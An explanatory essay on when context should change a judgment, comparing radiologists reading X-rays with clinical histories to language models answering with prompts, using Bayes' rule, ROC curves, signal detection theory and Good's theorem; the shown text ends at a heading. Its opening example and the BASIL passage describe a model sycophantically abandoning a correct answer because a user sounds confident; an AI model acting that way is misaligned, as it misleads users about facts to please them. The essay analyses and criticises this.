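# When a model's judgment should and should not shift with the context it is given

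## How histories and prompts can change a judgment

A judgment depends on the item judged and on its *context*, meaning any other information the judge has. Radiologists read X-rays and scans alongside a note about the patient. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer a question in light of the other text they receive with it. A *context effect* is a change in judgment caused by a change in context while the item stays the same. Radiologists have run experiments on these effects since at least 1963, and researchers now run very similar ones on language models. Some context effects are sound uses of evidence and others are errors, and the two can look alike to an observer.

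A chest X-ray shows a faint white patch low in the right lung. If the accompanying note mentions three days of fever and cough, the radiologist reports probable pneumonia. If the note instead describes a patient with no fever, ten kilograms of weight loss and forty years of smoking, the radiologist reports a possible tumour and recommends a CT scan. Few doctors would object to that change. But if the radiologist reported clear lungs when the note mentioned a routine check-up, and a patch in the right lung when it mentioned fever, one of those descriptions of the film would be wrong, whatever illness the patient had.

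Suppose a user asks a language model whether 111 is a prime number. It isn't, since 3 × 37 = 111. If the user adds "I'm fairly sure it is" and the model switches to yes, the model has made a mistake, because the user's confidence doesn't change the factors. If the user adds instead that the exercise is in binary, the model should switch to yes, because 111 in binary is seven, which is prime. The question and the change of answer are the same in both cases, but the first is a *spurious shift*, which the context does not justify, and the second is a *legitimate shift*, whose direction and size the context does justify. AI researchers usually call both *prompt sensitivity*.

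### What a radiology request contains

A radiologist's context comes mostly from the request form, which the referring doctor fills in. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020) systematically reviewed 20 studies in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*. Their definition of clinical information includes the patient's current problem, past and coexisting illnesses, medications, allergies, whether the patient has fasted, the suspected diagnosis and the question the doctor wants answered. The form may go first to the radiographer, who takes the images and passes them to the radiologist with the form. If it goes straight to the radiologist, they use it to choose how to scan and later read it again alongside the images.

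Real forms often lack some of the items on that list. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Can radiology requisition quality reflect clinical reasoning?*, graded 1,291 emergency CT requests from one Shanghai hospital on three elements: a working diagnosis, clinical information and a diagnostic question. Of these requests, 97% gave a working diagnosis, but only 29% included a diagnostic question, and 22% had all three elements in full. One request for a knee scan consisted of the characters "11111". The percentages are approximate, since a second radiologist who regraded 100 of the forms agreed with the first on the overall grade 79% of the time. Other hospitals may do better.

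Leaving a question out of a request can change what a radiologist reports. In one study that Castillo and colleagues review, radiologists reading MRI scans of the neck described the vertebral arteries in every case when they were asked about them and in none when they weren't. In another, reports on children's X-rays gave the position of a feeding tube's tip in 134 of 141 cases when the request included that question, and in 4 of 13 when it did not. The radiologists may have seen the same things either way, but they had a different question to answer, and their reports should reflect that.

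The doctor who requests an imaging report is usually the one who acts on it. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, the referring doctor shares responsibility for obtaining the results and acting on them. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010) supports radiologists who insist on clinical data with every request. The radiologist's opinion therefore already reflects the history the doctor supplied. If the doctor treats that opinion as independent evidence and combines it with the history, the history is counted twice.

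### What a prompt contains

A language model's equivalent of the request form is its prompt, which is everything it receives before it answers. A person typing into a chat window sees only part of it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, defines the input as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages are the model's own earlier turns, and tool messages hold the output of programs such as a web search.

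*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) proposes a notation for prompts and shows how much each role can hold. The system message may contain instructions, a persona, tool descriptions and limits on behaviour, while assistant messages may contain earlier reasoning and answers. Retrieved documents can arrive as tool output or inside a user message. OpenAI describes the user role as partly "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so one user message can hold a question, a pasted lab report, the user's theory about the report and unrelated remarks.

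The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and answers by continuing the sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that the software converts the list of messages into this sequence and inserts special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins. The model has to learn in training what these markers mean. Different models use different markers, even when they descend from the same base model, and using the wrong ones makes performance much worse. Evidence and chatter arrive in the same sequence, and any earlier part of it can affect the answer. Conversation depends on this, since a follow-up question would make no sense without the turns before it.

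Within a single message, the model usually lacks even those markers. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) asked 20 models to edit a pasted text, with a casual remark from the user on the line below it. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. For example, "I barely slept last night" became "After a sleepless night, I can't decide whether this approach is justified" in a revised technical question. Explicit markers around the pasted text cut the rate significantly in 19 of the 20 models. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 19% to 2%.

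OpenAI ranks the roles by authority. System messages override developer messages, which override user messages, while tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. This ranking determines which instructions the model follows, but not how much it should believe each source. A lab result in a tool message may still be the best evidence in the prompt, even though it has no authority. A user can require a one-word answer, but claiming that 111 is prime in decimal doesn't make it so. OpenAI's August 2026 revision of the document addresses belief more directly by clarifying how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

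### What is visible, what is true and what to do

The suggested report format of the American College of Radiology runs from findings to an impression (the conclusion or diagnosis), with any advice on further tests after that. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, describes what referring doctors look for in much the same terms: the relevant findings, an opinion on the likely cause, and guidance on further investigation where it would help. Behind this layout are three separate questions, and a judge of any kind may face one or all of them:

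- What is visible in the item?
- What is probably true, given the item and everything else?
- What should someone do?

In the earlier example, whether the film shows a patch in the right lung, and how large it is, does not depend on whether the patient smokes. The smoking and weight loss do affect how likely the patch is to be a tumour, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence, can specify by how much. They also affect the decision to order a CT scan, which depends on that probability. An allergy to the contrast dye used in some scans is almost no evidence of a tumour, but it may well change which scan the doctor orders.

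The same division applies to a model. Someone pastes in a contract, mentions that they have already paid a deposit, and asks for advice. The deposit doesn't change the wording of clause 7. It may affect whether the other side can enforce the clause, and it surely affects whether the person should walk away. A model that quotes clause 7 differently because of the deposit has misreported the contract, even if its final advice is fine.

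Context can help someone look, which complicates the first question. Rickett, Finlay and Jagger (1992), one of the studies in the review by Castillo and colleagues, had seven readers judge 50 X-rays of injured limbs twice, once with a bare description such as "injured hand" and once with the exact site of the symptoms. Correct readings rose from 253 to 281 out of 350 when readers had the exact site. Knowing the site tells the reader where to search without changing what is on the film. It could also make the reader more willing to call a doubtful line a fracture, and we can't separate these two effects using only the total of correct readings.

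### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

Separating them requires two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the disease that the reader reports as positive. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the disease that the reader reports as negative. A *false positive* is a positive report on a case without the disease, so the false positive rate is one minus the specificity. The invented counts below are for one reader who judges 300 films, 100 with a disease and 200 without, first without the patient's history and then with it.

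| Reading | Disease present, reported positive | Disease present, reported negative | Disease absent, reported positive | Disease absent, reported negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without history | 60 | 40 | 20 | 180 |
| With history | 76 | 24 | 40 | 160 |

Sensitivity rises from 60% to 76% and specificity falls from 90% to 80%. The reader catches 16 more cases and raises 20 more false alarms. The number of correct answers falls only from 240 to 236 out of 300, and this change would differ with another mix of sick and healthy patients.

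The receiver operating characteristic curve, or *ROC curve*, is the standard tool for telling whether a reader has become better at seeing the disease or only more willing to report it. A reader who rates each film on a scale of suspicion has no single sensitivity, because each cut-off on the scale, or *threshold*, gives its own sensitivity and false positive rate. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every threshold. As *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains, the area under the curve summarises performance, from 0.5 for a test that carries no information to 1 for a perfect one. The area also equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one (ties count as half), so it measures *discrimination* without depending on any one threshold.

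On the textbook model, in which suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, the two rows of the table lie on practically the same ROC curve, with an area of about 0.86. The invented reader is no better at telling the groups apart with the history than without it, and has only lowered the threshold. Lowering it may still be right if the history makes disease more likely.

Real studies have also found that clinical information can help readers tell normal from abnormal X-rays, beyond any change in their threshold. Sarwar and colleagues (2014), also in the review, had seven readers look for subtle fractures in 226 foot X-rays, first with a written history and then with a drawing that marked the painful spot. Sensitivity rose from 67% to 73%, while specificity stayed about level, at 93% and 94%. A lower threshold alone would have reduced specificity, so the drawing probably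 helped readers find fractures. Song and colleagues (1992) measured the area under the ROC curve directly. For eight readers and 109 X-rays of various kinds, it averaged 0.75 without the clinical history and 0.84 with it. These studies are respectable but not strong, and the median score in the review was 4 out of 9 on a checklist of study quality.

### The paired test

Of the 20 studies in the review, 16 used roughly the same design, a *paired test*. The experimenter gives the judge the same item in two or more contexts and compares the answers. Because the item stays the same, a film that is hard to judge can't make one context look worse than another.

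The main problem with testing human readers twice is that they may remember the case. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, an article on scans of the colon, notes that studies of this type often leave at least a month between two readings of the same case. However, a reader's standards may drift over a longer gap, as *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* points out. The order of the readings can also matter. In *Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy*, 38 specialists judged images of the cervix with and without the patient's smear result. One group saw the cases without the result first and the other saw them with it first, with six weeks between rounds. Biopsies supplied the correct answers.

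A language model normally starts a fresh conversation with no memory of the previous one, so experimenters don't need to wait between trials. But on ordinary settings, a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. Panthi and colleagues mostly used the setting that minimises this randomness, and they compared every output with the one the model gave without the user's remark.

Their counts show why the direction of the changes matters as well as the number. For the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, they compared a remark directly below the pasted text with the same remark after an empty line. Of 297 pairs, there were 18 in which the model absorbed the remark only without the empty line and 14 in which it did so only with the line. If the empty line made no difference, a split at least that uneven among the 32 changed outcomes would arise by chance about 60% of the time. Markers around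 the pasted text gave a split of 81 to 0. If each change were as likely to go one way as the other, the probability of a split that lopsided would be 2 × (1/2)⁸¹, or about 8 in 10²⁵.

The mistake in that experiment is easy to recognise because nobody wants a remark about sleep when they ask a technical question. Usually a changed answer is not such clear evidence of a mistake. Leslie, Jones and Goddard (2000), also covered in the review by Castillo and colleagues, collected 100 reports on CT scans from radiologists who knew only the patient's name, age and sex, and then showed them the request for the scan. The radiologists changed 19 reports, and most of the changes improved accuracy, so it would be wrong to count every change as an error.

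In five of the same study's cases, the clinical information in the request was wrong, and in three of those the report got worse. The radiologists may still have given a plausible history about the weight it deserved. A model can also shift for a bad reason and be right, as when it gives in to a confident user who happens to be correct. Checking an answer against the truth shows whether the shift helped in that case, but whether it was justified depends on what the judge had reason to believe about the context at the time and how far that should have moved the answer.

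## What probability theory says context should change

How far context should move an answer depends on how probable the answer was beforehand and how strongly the context favours it over the alternative. Bayes' rule combines the two. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

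odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *prior* is the probability before the evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability after it. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the patient has the disease than if they don't. For a positive test result, it equals sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. In *Using Bayes' rule in diagnostic testing*, Johnson (2017) recommends the version of Bayes' rule that uses this ratio to fellow doctors, because the usual version, written in probabilities, can make a simple principle look obscure.

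### One history and one film

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of the patients a hospital sends for a chest X-ray have a certain lung disease. A suggestive history, such as fever with a cough, is present in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, so it has a likelihood ratio of 9. The X-ray shows a white patch in 60% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, so the patch has a likelihood ratio of 3.

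The history raises the odds from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 1, or 50%. The patch then raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%. Without the history, the patch would have raised them only to 3 to 9, or 25%. Knowing the history therefore legitimately raises the answer for the same film by 50 percentage points.

Now suppose the radiologist has read the request form and reports a probability of 75%. The clinician, who wrote the form, has already reached 50% from the history and assumes the report reflects only the film. Going from 10% to 75% multiplies the odds by 27, so the clinician multiplies odds of 1 to 1 by 27 and arrives at 96%. This counts the history's factor of 9 twice. Among 100 patients with this history and this film, the clinician would expect about 4 to be free of the disease, but 25 are.

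The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients, assuming that the clinician makes this mistake with every report.

| History | Film | Patients with disease | Patients without | Correct probability | After double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestive | Patch | 54 | 18 | 75% | 96% |
| Suggestive | Clear | 36 | 72 | 33% | 82% |
| Not suggestive | Patch | 6 | 162 | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Not suggestive | Clear | 4 | 648 | 0.6% | 0.07% |

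Double counting also makes the clinician too confident that patients without the suggestive history are healthy. Among such patients with a patch on the film, about 1 in 28 has the disease, but the clinician believes the figure is about 1 in 240.

The radiologist could avoid the problem by reporting only what the film adds, a factor of 3, and leaving the history to the clinician. Or the radiologist could report 75% as the final probability, and the clinician could accept it as it stands. Either works if both people know which figure the radiologist is reporting. Kaye (2015) similarly argues in *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* that a judge or jury can't properly weigh an expert witness's opinion that mixes scientific evidence with other information unless they know which part is which.

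Data on the radiologist's past performance can help, but only if they are conditioned on what the clinician already knows. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) examines how recipients of an expert's opinion can use such data to calculate their own likelihood ratio for it. In the example, the radiologist reports 75% for 54 of the 100 patients with the disease and 18 of the 900 without, which gives the report a likelihood ratio of 27. Among patients with the suggestive history, the radiologist gives the same report for 54 of the 90 with the disease and 18 of the 90 without, a ratio of 3. Both ratios are accurate, but a clinician who has already used the history needs the ratio of 3.

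Researchers can make a similar mistake when they measure whether context helps. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) describes a study of women with breast symptoms, in which readers judged ultrasound scans with or without the earlier mammogram on view. The area under the ROC curve was 4.6% higher with the mammogram. But doctors already have the mammogram, so they need to know how accurate the two tests are together. By that measure, the two ways of reading the ultrasound differed much less.

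### When the ratios don't multiply

Multiplying 9 by 3 assumes that, among patients with the disease, the film shows a patch equally often whatever the history, and that the same holds among patients without it. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*. If D is the disease, H the history and F the finding on the film, the rule without this assumption is:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(H | D) / P(H | not D) × P(F | D, H) / P(F | not D, H)

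Here P(F | D, H) means the probability of the finding in a patient who has both the disease and the history. The last ratio is the film's likelihood ratio among patients with that history, and it can differ a lot from the ratio among patients in general. Suppose old scarring gives some healthy people both a cough and a patch on their films. If 40% of healthy patients with the suggestive history show a patch, the film's ratio drops from 3 to 1.5, and the correct probability of disease is 60% instead of 75%. If the history instead indicates severe disease, which shows up on 80% of films, the ratio rises to 4 and the probability to 80%.

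Weisenthal and Chowdhry (2025) argue in *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* that standard medical reasoning usually ignores this. In their example, a patient has a swollen leg and a possible blood clot. The doctor first estimates the probability of a clot from the Wells score, which accounts for symptoms such as tenderness and swelling, and then applies the published sensitivity and specificity of ultrasound. Those figures describe patients in general, but the ultrasound's true sensitivity probably depends on the score, because severe clots are often easier to detect and the symptoms in the score partly reflect severity. Weisenthal and Chowdhry call this an "information mismatch" because the prior reflects the patient's details and the likelihood ratio doesn't.

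Repeated tests raise the same problem. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* uses a bowel cancer test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90.1%. If doctors test everyone twice and treat one positive result as enough, the combined sensitivity would be 99% and the specificity 81.1%, provided the results are conditionally independent. The review considers a positive correlation more plausible, in which case the second test catches fewer of the cancers that the first one missed. If the correlation hasn't been measured, the review recommends trying a range of values. In the extreme case, the second result copies the first and adds no evidence. Similarly, a prompt with three news articles copied from one press release contains roughly as much evidence as the press release alone.

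### How context can properly act

In the worked example, the history changes the prior by making the disease more likely before anyone looks at the film. Context can also change how strongly the film counts as evidence. The heart usually looks larger on a chest X-ray taken lying down than on one taken standing up. Suppose a standing film shows an enlarged heart in 60% of patients with heart failure and 10% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 6. For a film taken lying down, suppose the figures are 70% and 35%, a ratio of 2. With a prior of 10%, an enlarged heart raises the probability of heart failure to 40% on the standing film and 18% on the one taken lying down. The radiologist therefore needs to know the patient's position, even if the position itself is not evidence of heart failure. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*,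 similarly suggests that fingerprint analysts might be told what surface a print came from.

Context can also change the question, as it did in the requests about a feeding tube, or change how much harm an error would do. Leaving tomorrow for a winter at an Antarctic station doesn't make a patient more likely to have pneumonia, but it means that missing it would do more harm.

Some context does none of these things. If the referring doctor's surname begins with M equally often for patients with and without the disease, that initial has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. It should not change the judgment, provided it also has no bearing on the meaning of the film, the question or the costs.

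Most context is more informative than a surname but less informative than a telling history. A detail with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 should move a probability of 10% to 10.9%. A judge who moves to 40% has treated the detail as if its ratio were 6, and most of that shift is unwarranted even though its direction is right.

### Where to set the threshold

A radiologist who has to write "positive" or "negative" needs a threshold as well as a probability. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, models how a judge turns uncertain evidence into a yes or a no. In the standard version, which Landy presents in *Signal Detection Theory*, each case gives the judge a single number for the strength of the evidence. This number follows a bell curve among cases without the disease, and another of the same width but with a higher average among cases with it. The distance between the two averages,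 in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime") and measures discrimination. The judge reports a positive whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, c.

The best threshold depends on the prior and on the costs of the two kinds of error. A positive report is worthwhile when the posterior odds of disease exceed the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. By Bayes' rule, that happens when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds

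β = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative)

where p is the prior probability of disease. If the judge measures evidence in standard deviations above the average for cases without the disease, the matching threshold is

c = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′

Context that changes only the prior or the costs should therefore change c but not d′. For the invented reader in the earlier table of 300 films, d′ barely changed, from 1.53 without the history to 1.55 with it, while c fell from 1.28 to 0.84.

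The next table gives the best performance available to a reader with a d′ of 1.54 in three situations.

| Situation | β | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 10%, errors equally costly | 9 | 26% | 1% |
| History raises the prior to 50%, errors equally costly | 1 | 78% | 22% |
| Prior of 10%, a miss nine times as costly as a false alarm | 1 | 78% | 22% |

The last two rows have the same error rates, so an experimenter can't tell from a change in these rates whether the reader has come to think the disease is more likely or has become more worried about missing it. To find out, the experimenter has to ask the reader for a probability.

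The prior can matter just as much when the harms assigned to each error are more realistic. The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* gives the example of a disease for which a missed case loses half a year of life and a false positive loses a twentieth of a year. When 10% of the population has the disease, β is 0.9, and the best threshold gives a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 17%. When only 1% has it, β is 9.9, and the best threshold gives a sensitivity of 42% and a false positive rate of 1%. The lower sensitivity comes from the change in threshold and doesn't mean the test is worse in the second population.

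Choosing a threshold by a standard formula still involves weighing missed cases against false alarms. Youden's index, a common method, picks the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* points out that the implied weighting depends on how common the disease is. At a prevalence of 10%, a missed case counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and at 1%, as 99 times as bad. Few doctors who use the index can have intended those weightings. People also find it hard to set good thresholds by instinct, and Landy cites evidence that they do it badly when the prior is far from 50%.

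A lower threshold makes each positive report weaker evidence. For the reader of the 300 films, the likelihood ratio of a positive report is 6 without the history (60% divided by 10%) and 3.8 with it (76% divided by 20%). A clinician who doesn't know that the history lowered the threshold will give the report too much weight and so count part of the history twice.

When each condition supplies only one sensitivity and one specificity, it can be hard to tell whether discrimination improved or the threshold moved. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, compares two hypothetical tests, each right in 87% of cases. One has a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%, and the other has 40% and 4%. If the scores for positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width, the test with the higher sensitivity discriminates better. But Metz shows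 that a single ROC curve of another shape could pass through both points, in which case the tests differ only in their thresholds. He recommends asking image readers to rate their confidence in about five grades, which gives four points on the curve instead of one.

### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a paper on why people should use all the evidence they can get for free. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide than one based on less. Frank Ramsey had already proved a version of the answer in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

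Good considered someone who must choose between several acts and can first make an observation without giving anything up. This person updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Good proved that observing first never has lower expected utility than choosing straight away. It has higher expected utility unless one act would be best whatever the observation was.

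To prove this, let g(k, j) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given k. Someone who sees the result before acting can pick the best act for each k, so their expected utility is the sum over k of the largest g(k, j). Without looking, they have to pick one act for every result, so the most they can expect is the largest sum over k of g(k, j) that any single act gives. They could still pick that act after looking, whatever the result, so looking can't lower their expected utility.

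In the worked example, suppose the clinician must decide whether to treat each patient, and that treating a healthy person is as bad as failing to treat a sick one. Treatment then makes sense when the probability that the patient is sick is above 50%. With no information, the clinician treats nobody and makes 100 errors per 1,000 patients. The film alone never raises the probability above 25%, so there are still 100 errors. The history alone raises it to exactly 50%, where treating and not treating are equally good, so it doesn't help either. With both, the clinician treats the 72 patients who have the suggestive history and a patch. This leaves 46 sick patients untreated and treats 18 healthy ones, for a total of 64 errors.

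Those 18 healthy patients would have been better off if the clinician had known less, but Good's theorem allows for such cases because it is about expected performance.

Double counting removes the whole gain. The clinician who counts the history twice puts the probability of disease at 82% for patients with a suggestive history and a clear film, and so treats all 180 patients with that history. Ninety of them are healthy, and 10 sick patients without the history go untreated, so there are again 100 errors. This doesn't contradict Good, because he considered one person using their own evidence correctly, and this clinician has misunderstood what went into the radiologist's report. The same difficulty arises in the criminalist's paradox. *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* (Sikorski and Gebharter, 2025) uses that paradox to argue that an expert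 should sometimes ignore relevant evidence.

If a reader does worse on average with free context than without it, at least one of Good's assumptions has failed. Skyrms lists several in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that making the observation doesn't change the situation, which he illustrates with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. Another is that people know they will update correctly and then act on the result. The context must also be free, and a long clinical history takes time and attention that the radiologist could have spent on the image. According to Wheeler, the traditional reply to apparent exceptions is that they all involve some hidden cost of learning.

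### The average of the updated probabilities

Bayes' rule also limits how far context can move a judge on average. Take every context that might arrive, and weight the probability the judge would then hold by the chance of that context arriving. The total must equal the probability the judge holds now:

P(D) = sum over contexts k of P(k) × P(D | k)

In the example, 18% of patients have the suggestive history, which raises their probability of disease from 10% to 50%. For the other 82%, the probability falls to 1.2%. The weighted average is still 10% because the large rise for a few patients balances the small fall for many.

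A judge who expects to be more confident tomorrow should therefore be more confident today. Skyrms shows that this rule doesn't depend on a particular account of how the judge learns, as long as the judge trusts the coming change of mind. For instance, someone who learned only that they would later put the probability at 75% would put it at 75% now.

A model can break this rule even when each of its answers looks reasonable. Suppose it puts the probability of pneumonia at 10% for an unspecified patient, raises it when a note reports fever, and leaves it at 10% when a note reports no fever. The last two answers average more than 10%. If fever is evidence for pneumonia, the absence of fever must be evidence against pneumonia, though perhaps weak evidence.

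A clinician who counts the history twice also breaks the rule. That clinician's final probabilities average 16% over all 1,000 patients in the first table, though only 10% have the disease. An observer who knew the overall rate could detect the mistake without knowing which patients were ill. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of good judgment, because a judge who ignored every history and film and always answered 10% would also pass.

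### Misleading test sets

Both results assume that the judge knows how reliable the context is, and an experiment can easily make that assumption false. Suppose the experimenter attaches the suggestive history to all 1,000 films, whether or not it is true, and doesn't tell the reader. The reader still gives it a likelihood ratio of 9, which was correct for the hospital's real patients. The reader then assigns a 75% probability of disease to the 240 patients with a patch and 33% to the 760 with a clear film. The average is 43%, but only 10% of the patients have the disease.

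If both kinds of error count equally, the reader labels all 240 patients who have a patch as positive. That produces 180 false positives and 40 missed cases, for a total of 220 errors. A reader who ignored the histories and called everyone negative would make 100 errors, so the reader who reasons correctly about real patients looks much worse on this test set. A test set in which every history is accurate has the opposite fault, because it rewards a reader who trusts histories too much.

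Such experiments still measure how much harm a false history can do, but they don't show that the reader gave the history too much weight. To test that, the experimenter can tell the reader beforehand that the histories are random. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so any effect on the reader's probabilities is spurious. The experimenter can also use histories in the proportions in which they really occur.

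### When nobody knows the likelihoods

The likelihood ratios in the example are invented, and real judges rarely have exact ones. In *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, Meester (2019) argues that a Bayesian analysis of a full criminal case isn't feasible, and that putting actual numbers on probabilities and priors raises serious problems. Teaching material from the University of California, San Francisco describes clinical diagnosis in practice as relying on intuitive, implicit estimates. It's just as hard to estimate how often a chatbot's users are right when they write "I'm fairly sure".

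This objection is a good one when the differences are small. If a reader moves to 80% and the formula gives 75%, the formula's inputs are probably not accurate enough to show that the reader is wrong. Larger mistakes are easier to show. If the history's likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 20, the right answer in the example lies between 57% and 87%. An answer of 96% would require a ratio of 81, so anyone who defends it has to explain why the history is 81 times as common among patients with the disease as among patients without it.

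Some checks don't require likelihood ratios. A detail that everyone agrees is irrelevant should have no effect, and evidence for a disease should not make a judge think it less likely. The order of the evidence shouldn't matter either, since 9 × 3 equals 3 × 9, although a reader who knows the history first may search the film more effectively. With enough records, researchers can also skip the ratios and count how many patients with a given history and finding had the disease. Weisenthal and Chowdhry discuss a version of this in which a statistical model estimates the final probability directly from the patient's details and the test result. This approach would require many new studies.

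An experimenter can also test a model against its own probabilities by asking for its prior and likelihoods, working out the posterior they imply, and comparing that with the posterior the model gives. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measures sycophancy this way. The check works even on questions with no agreed answer, but it tests only consistency. A model that started from a prior of 90% for a disease that 10% of patients have could still pass.

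## Chest radiographs read with a suggestive history

Nobody has measured the likelihood ratios of most clinical histories, so experiments on chest films usually compare what readers report with and without a history. *Interpretation of radiographs* (Doubilet and Herman, 1981) had readers judge the same seven chest films twice, once with an unrelated history and once with a history that suggested the abnormality. The films contained eight abnormalities, all subtle but unambiguous. According to Castillo and colleagues, readers detected 38% of the abnormalities with the unrelated history and 84% with the suggestive one. Readers also reported nine abnormalities that weren't there, all of them suggested by the history.

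Those nine errors are consistent with readers lowering their threshold for whatever the history mentioned, but a lower threshold alone would have raised the false positive rate sharply. On the bell-curve model from signal detection theory, a reader who started with a false positive rate of 5% and went from 38% to 84% only by lowering the threshold would have ended with a false positive rate of about 37%. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, describe the actual increase in false positives as small.

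That still doesn't show that readers saw the films better. Norman and colleagues point out that in this experiment, as in most of the early ones, the history agreed with the correct diagnosis. A reader who copied the history's suggestion without looking at the film would have reported most of the abnormalities. The set also had only eight abnormalities, so if the history made just one of them obvious, the average could have risen by as much as 12 percentage points.

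### Signs of bronchiolitis on ambiguous films

To test whether a history changes what readers see, an experimenter has to attach different histories to the same film and ask about the film's features separately from the diagnosis. *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* (Babcook, Norman and Coblentz, 1993) and a 1992 paper by Norman and colleagues appear to describe one such experiment. Four expert paediatric radiologists read 50 chest films, half of them from patients with bronchiolitis, a viral inflammation of the small airways in young children. They rated how likely bronchiolitis was and marked each of five signs, such as overinflated lungs and thickened airway walls, as present, absent or equivocal.

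The experimenters had classed 26 of the films as ambiguous. Two of the readers saw each of these with the note "fever, cough, and tachypnea" (rapid breathing), and the other two saw it with "preoperative screen in a well child". The clear films always carried a true note, and the first seven films were all clear, so that the readers would learn to trust the notes. Norman and colleagues then repeated the experiment with four first-year residents. The table shows the average number of signs, out of five, that readers reported on each ambiguous film, including signs they marked as equivocal.

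| Ambiguous films | Readers | Bronchiolitis note | Well-child note |
|---|---|---|---|
| From children without bronchiolitis | Experts | 1.36 | 0.67 |
| From children without bronchiolitis | Residents | 1.54 | 0.89 |
| From children with bronchiolitis | Experts | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| From children with bronchiolitis | Residents | 2.29 | 1.79 |

On films from children without the disease, the experts reported twice as many signs with the bronchiolitis note, but on films from children who had it, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The experts responded to the notes about as strongly as the residents did. When Norman and colleagues left out the signs marked as equivocal, the effect on the experts was no longer clearly significant (p = 0.09), so part of the effect came from readers marking signs "not sure" rather than "absent".

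The experts' ratings of the disease also rose with the bronchiolitis note, by between half a point and one point on a six-point scale. As a diagnosis, this shift is hard to fault, because the ambiguous films gave the experts almost no evidence either way. When the note was the same, their average rating was nearly the same for films from sick and healthy children. The diagnosis therefore had to depend almost entirely on the history. Yet even with a note describing fever, cough and rapid breathing, the experts' average rating stayed on the "absent" side of the scale. If they believed the notes, they arguably raised their ratings too little, unless they took the question to be about the film alone.

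The reported signs are harder to defend, and the two groups of researchers interpret them differently. Babcook and colleagues conclude that a history of bronchiolitis changes interpretation so much that features "apparently are seen even on normal radiographs". Norman and colleagues compared the results with earlier readings of the same films without any note. The bronchiolitis note produced no more false signs than no note, and most of the difference between the two notes came from the well-child note, which *reduced* the number of signs. That comparison is weak, however, because three radiologists had made the earlier readings over a year before, and only two of them took part in both experiments. In the earlier readings, the radiologists were also marking a checklist of bronchiolitis signs on films, half of which showed the disease, so they probably expected bronchiolitis without any note.

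In the earlier readings, each radiologist read every film twice, a week apart. In 25 of the 150 pairs of readings, four of the five signs changed, and in 20 of those 25 all four changed in the same direction, either towards bronchiolitis or away from it. If the signs had changed independently, this would have happened about three times. It looks as though the radiologists formed an overall impression of each film and judged the doubtful signs to fit it, even though nobody had asked them for a diagnosis. A history could easily affect the readings by changing that impression.

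Norman and colleagues think letting the history influence the reading can be good practice. A heart may look enlarged only because the patient was rotated, and an expert uses everything known about the patient to decide which apparent abnormalities are real. Fever and cough are relevant to "overinflation present" if it is a claim about the child's lungs, but not if it is a claim about how the film looks. Norman and colleagues see no reason to call the influence improper when radiologists normally receive true histories, although they warn against explaining away findings that don't fit. Getting the signs right also matters apart from the diagnosis, because some of them, such as a collapsed part of the lung, may need treatment whatever caused them.

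### A large study with no effect

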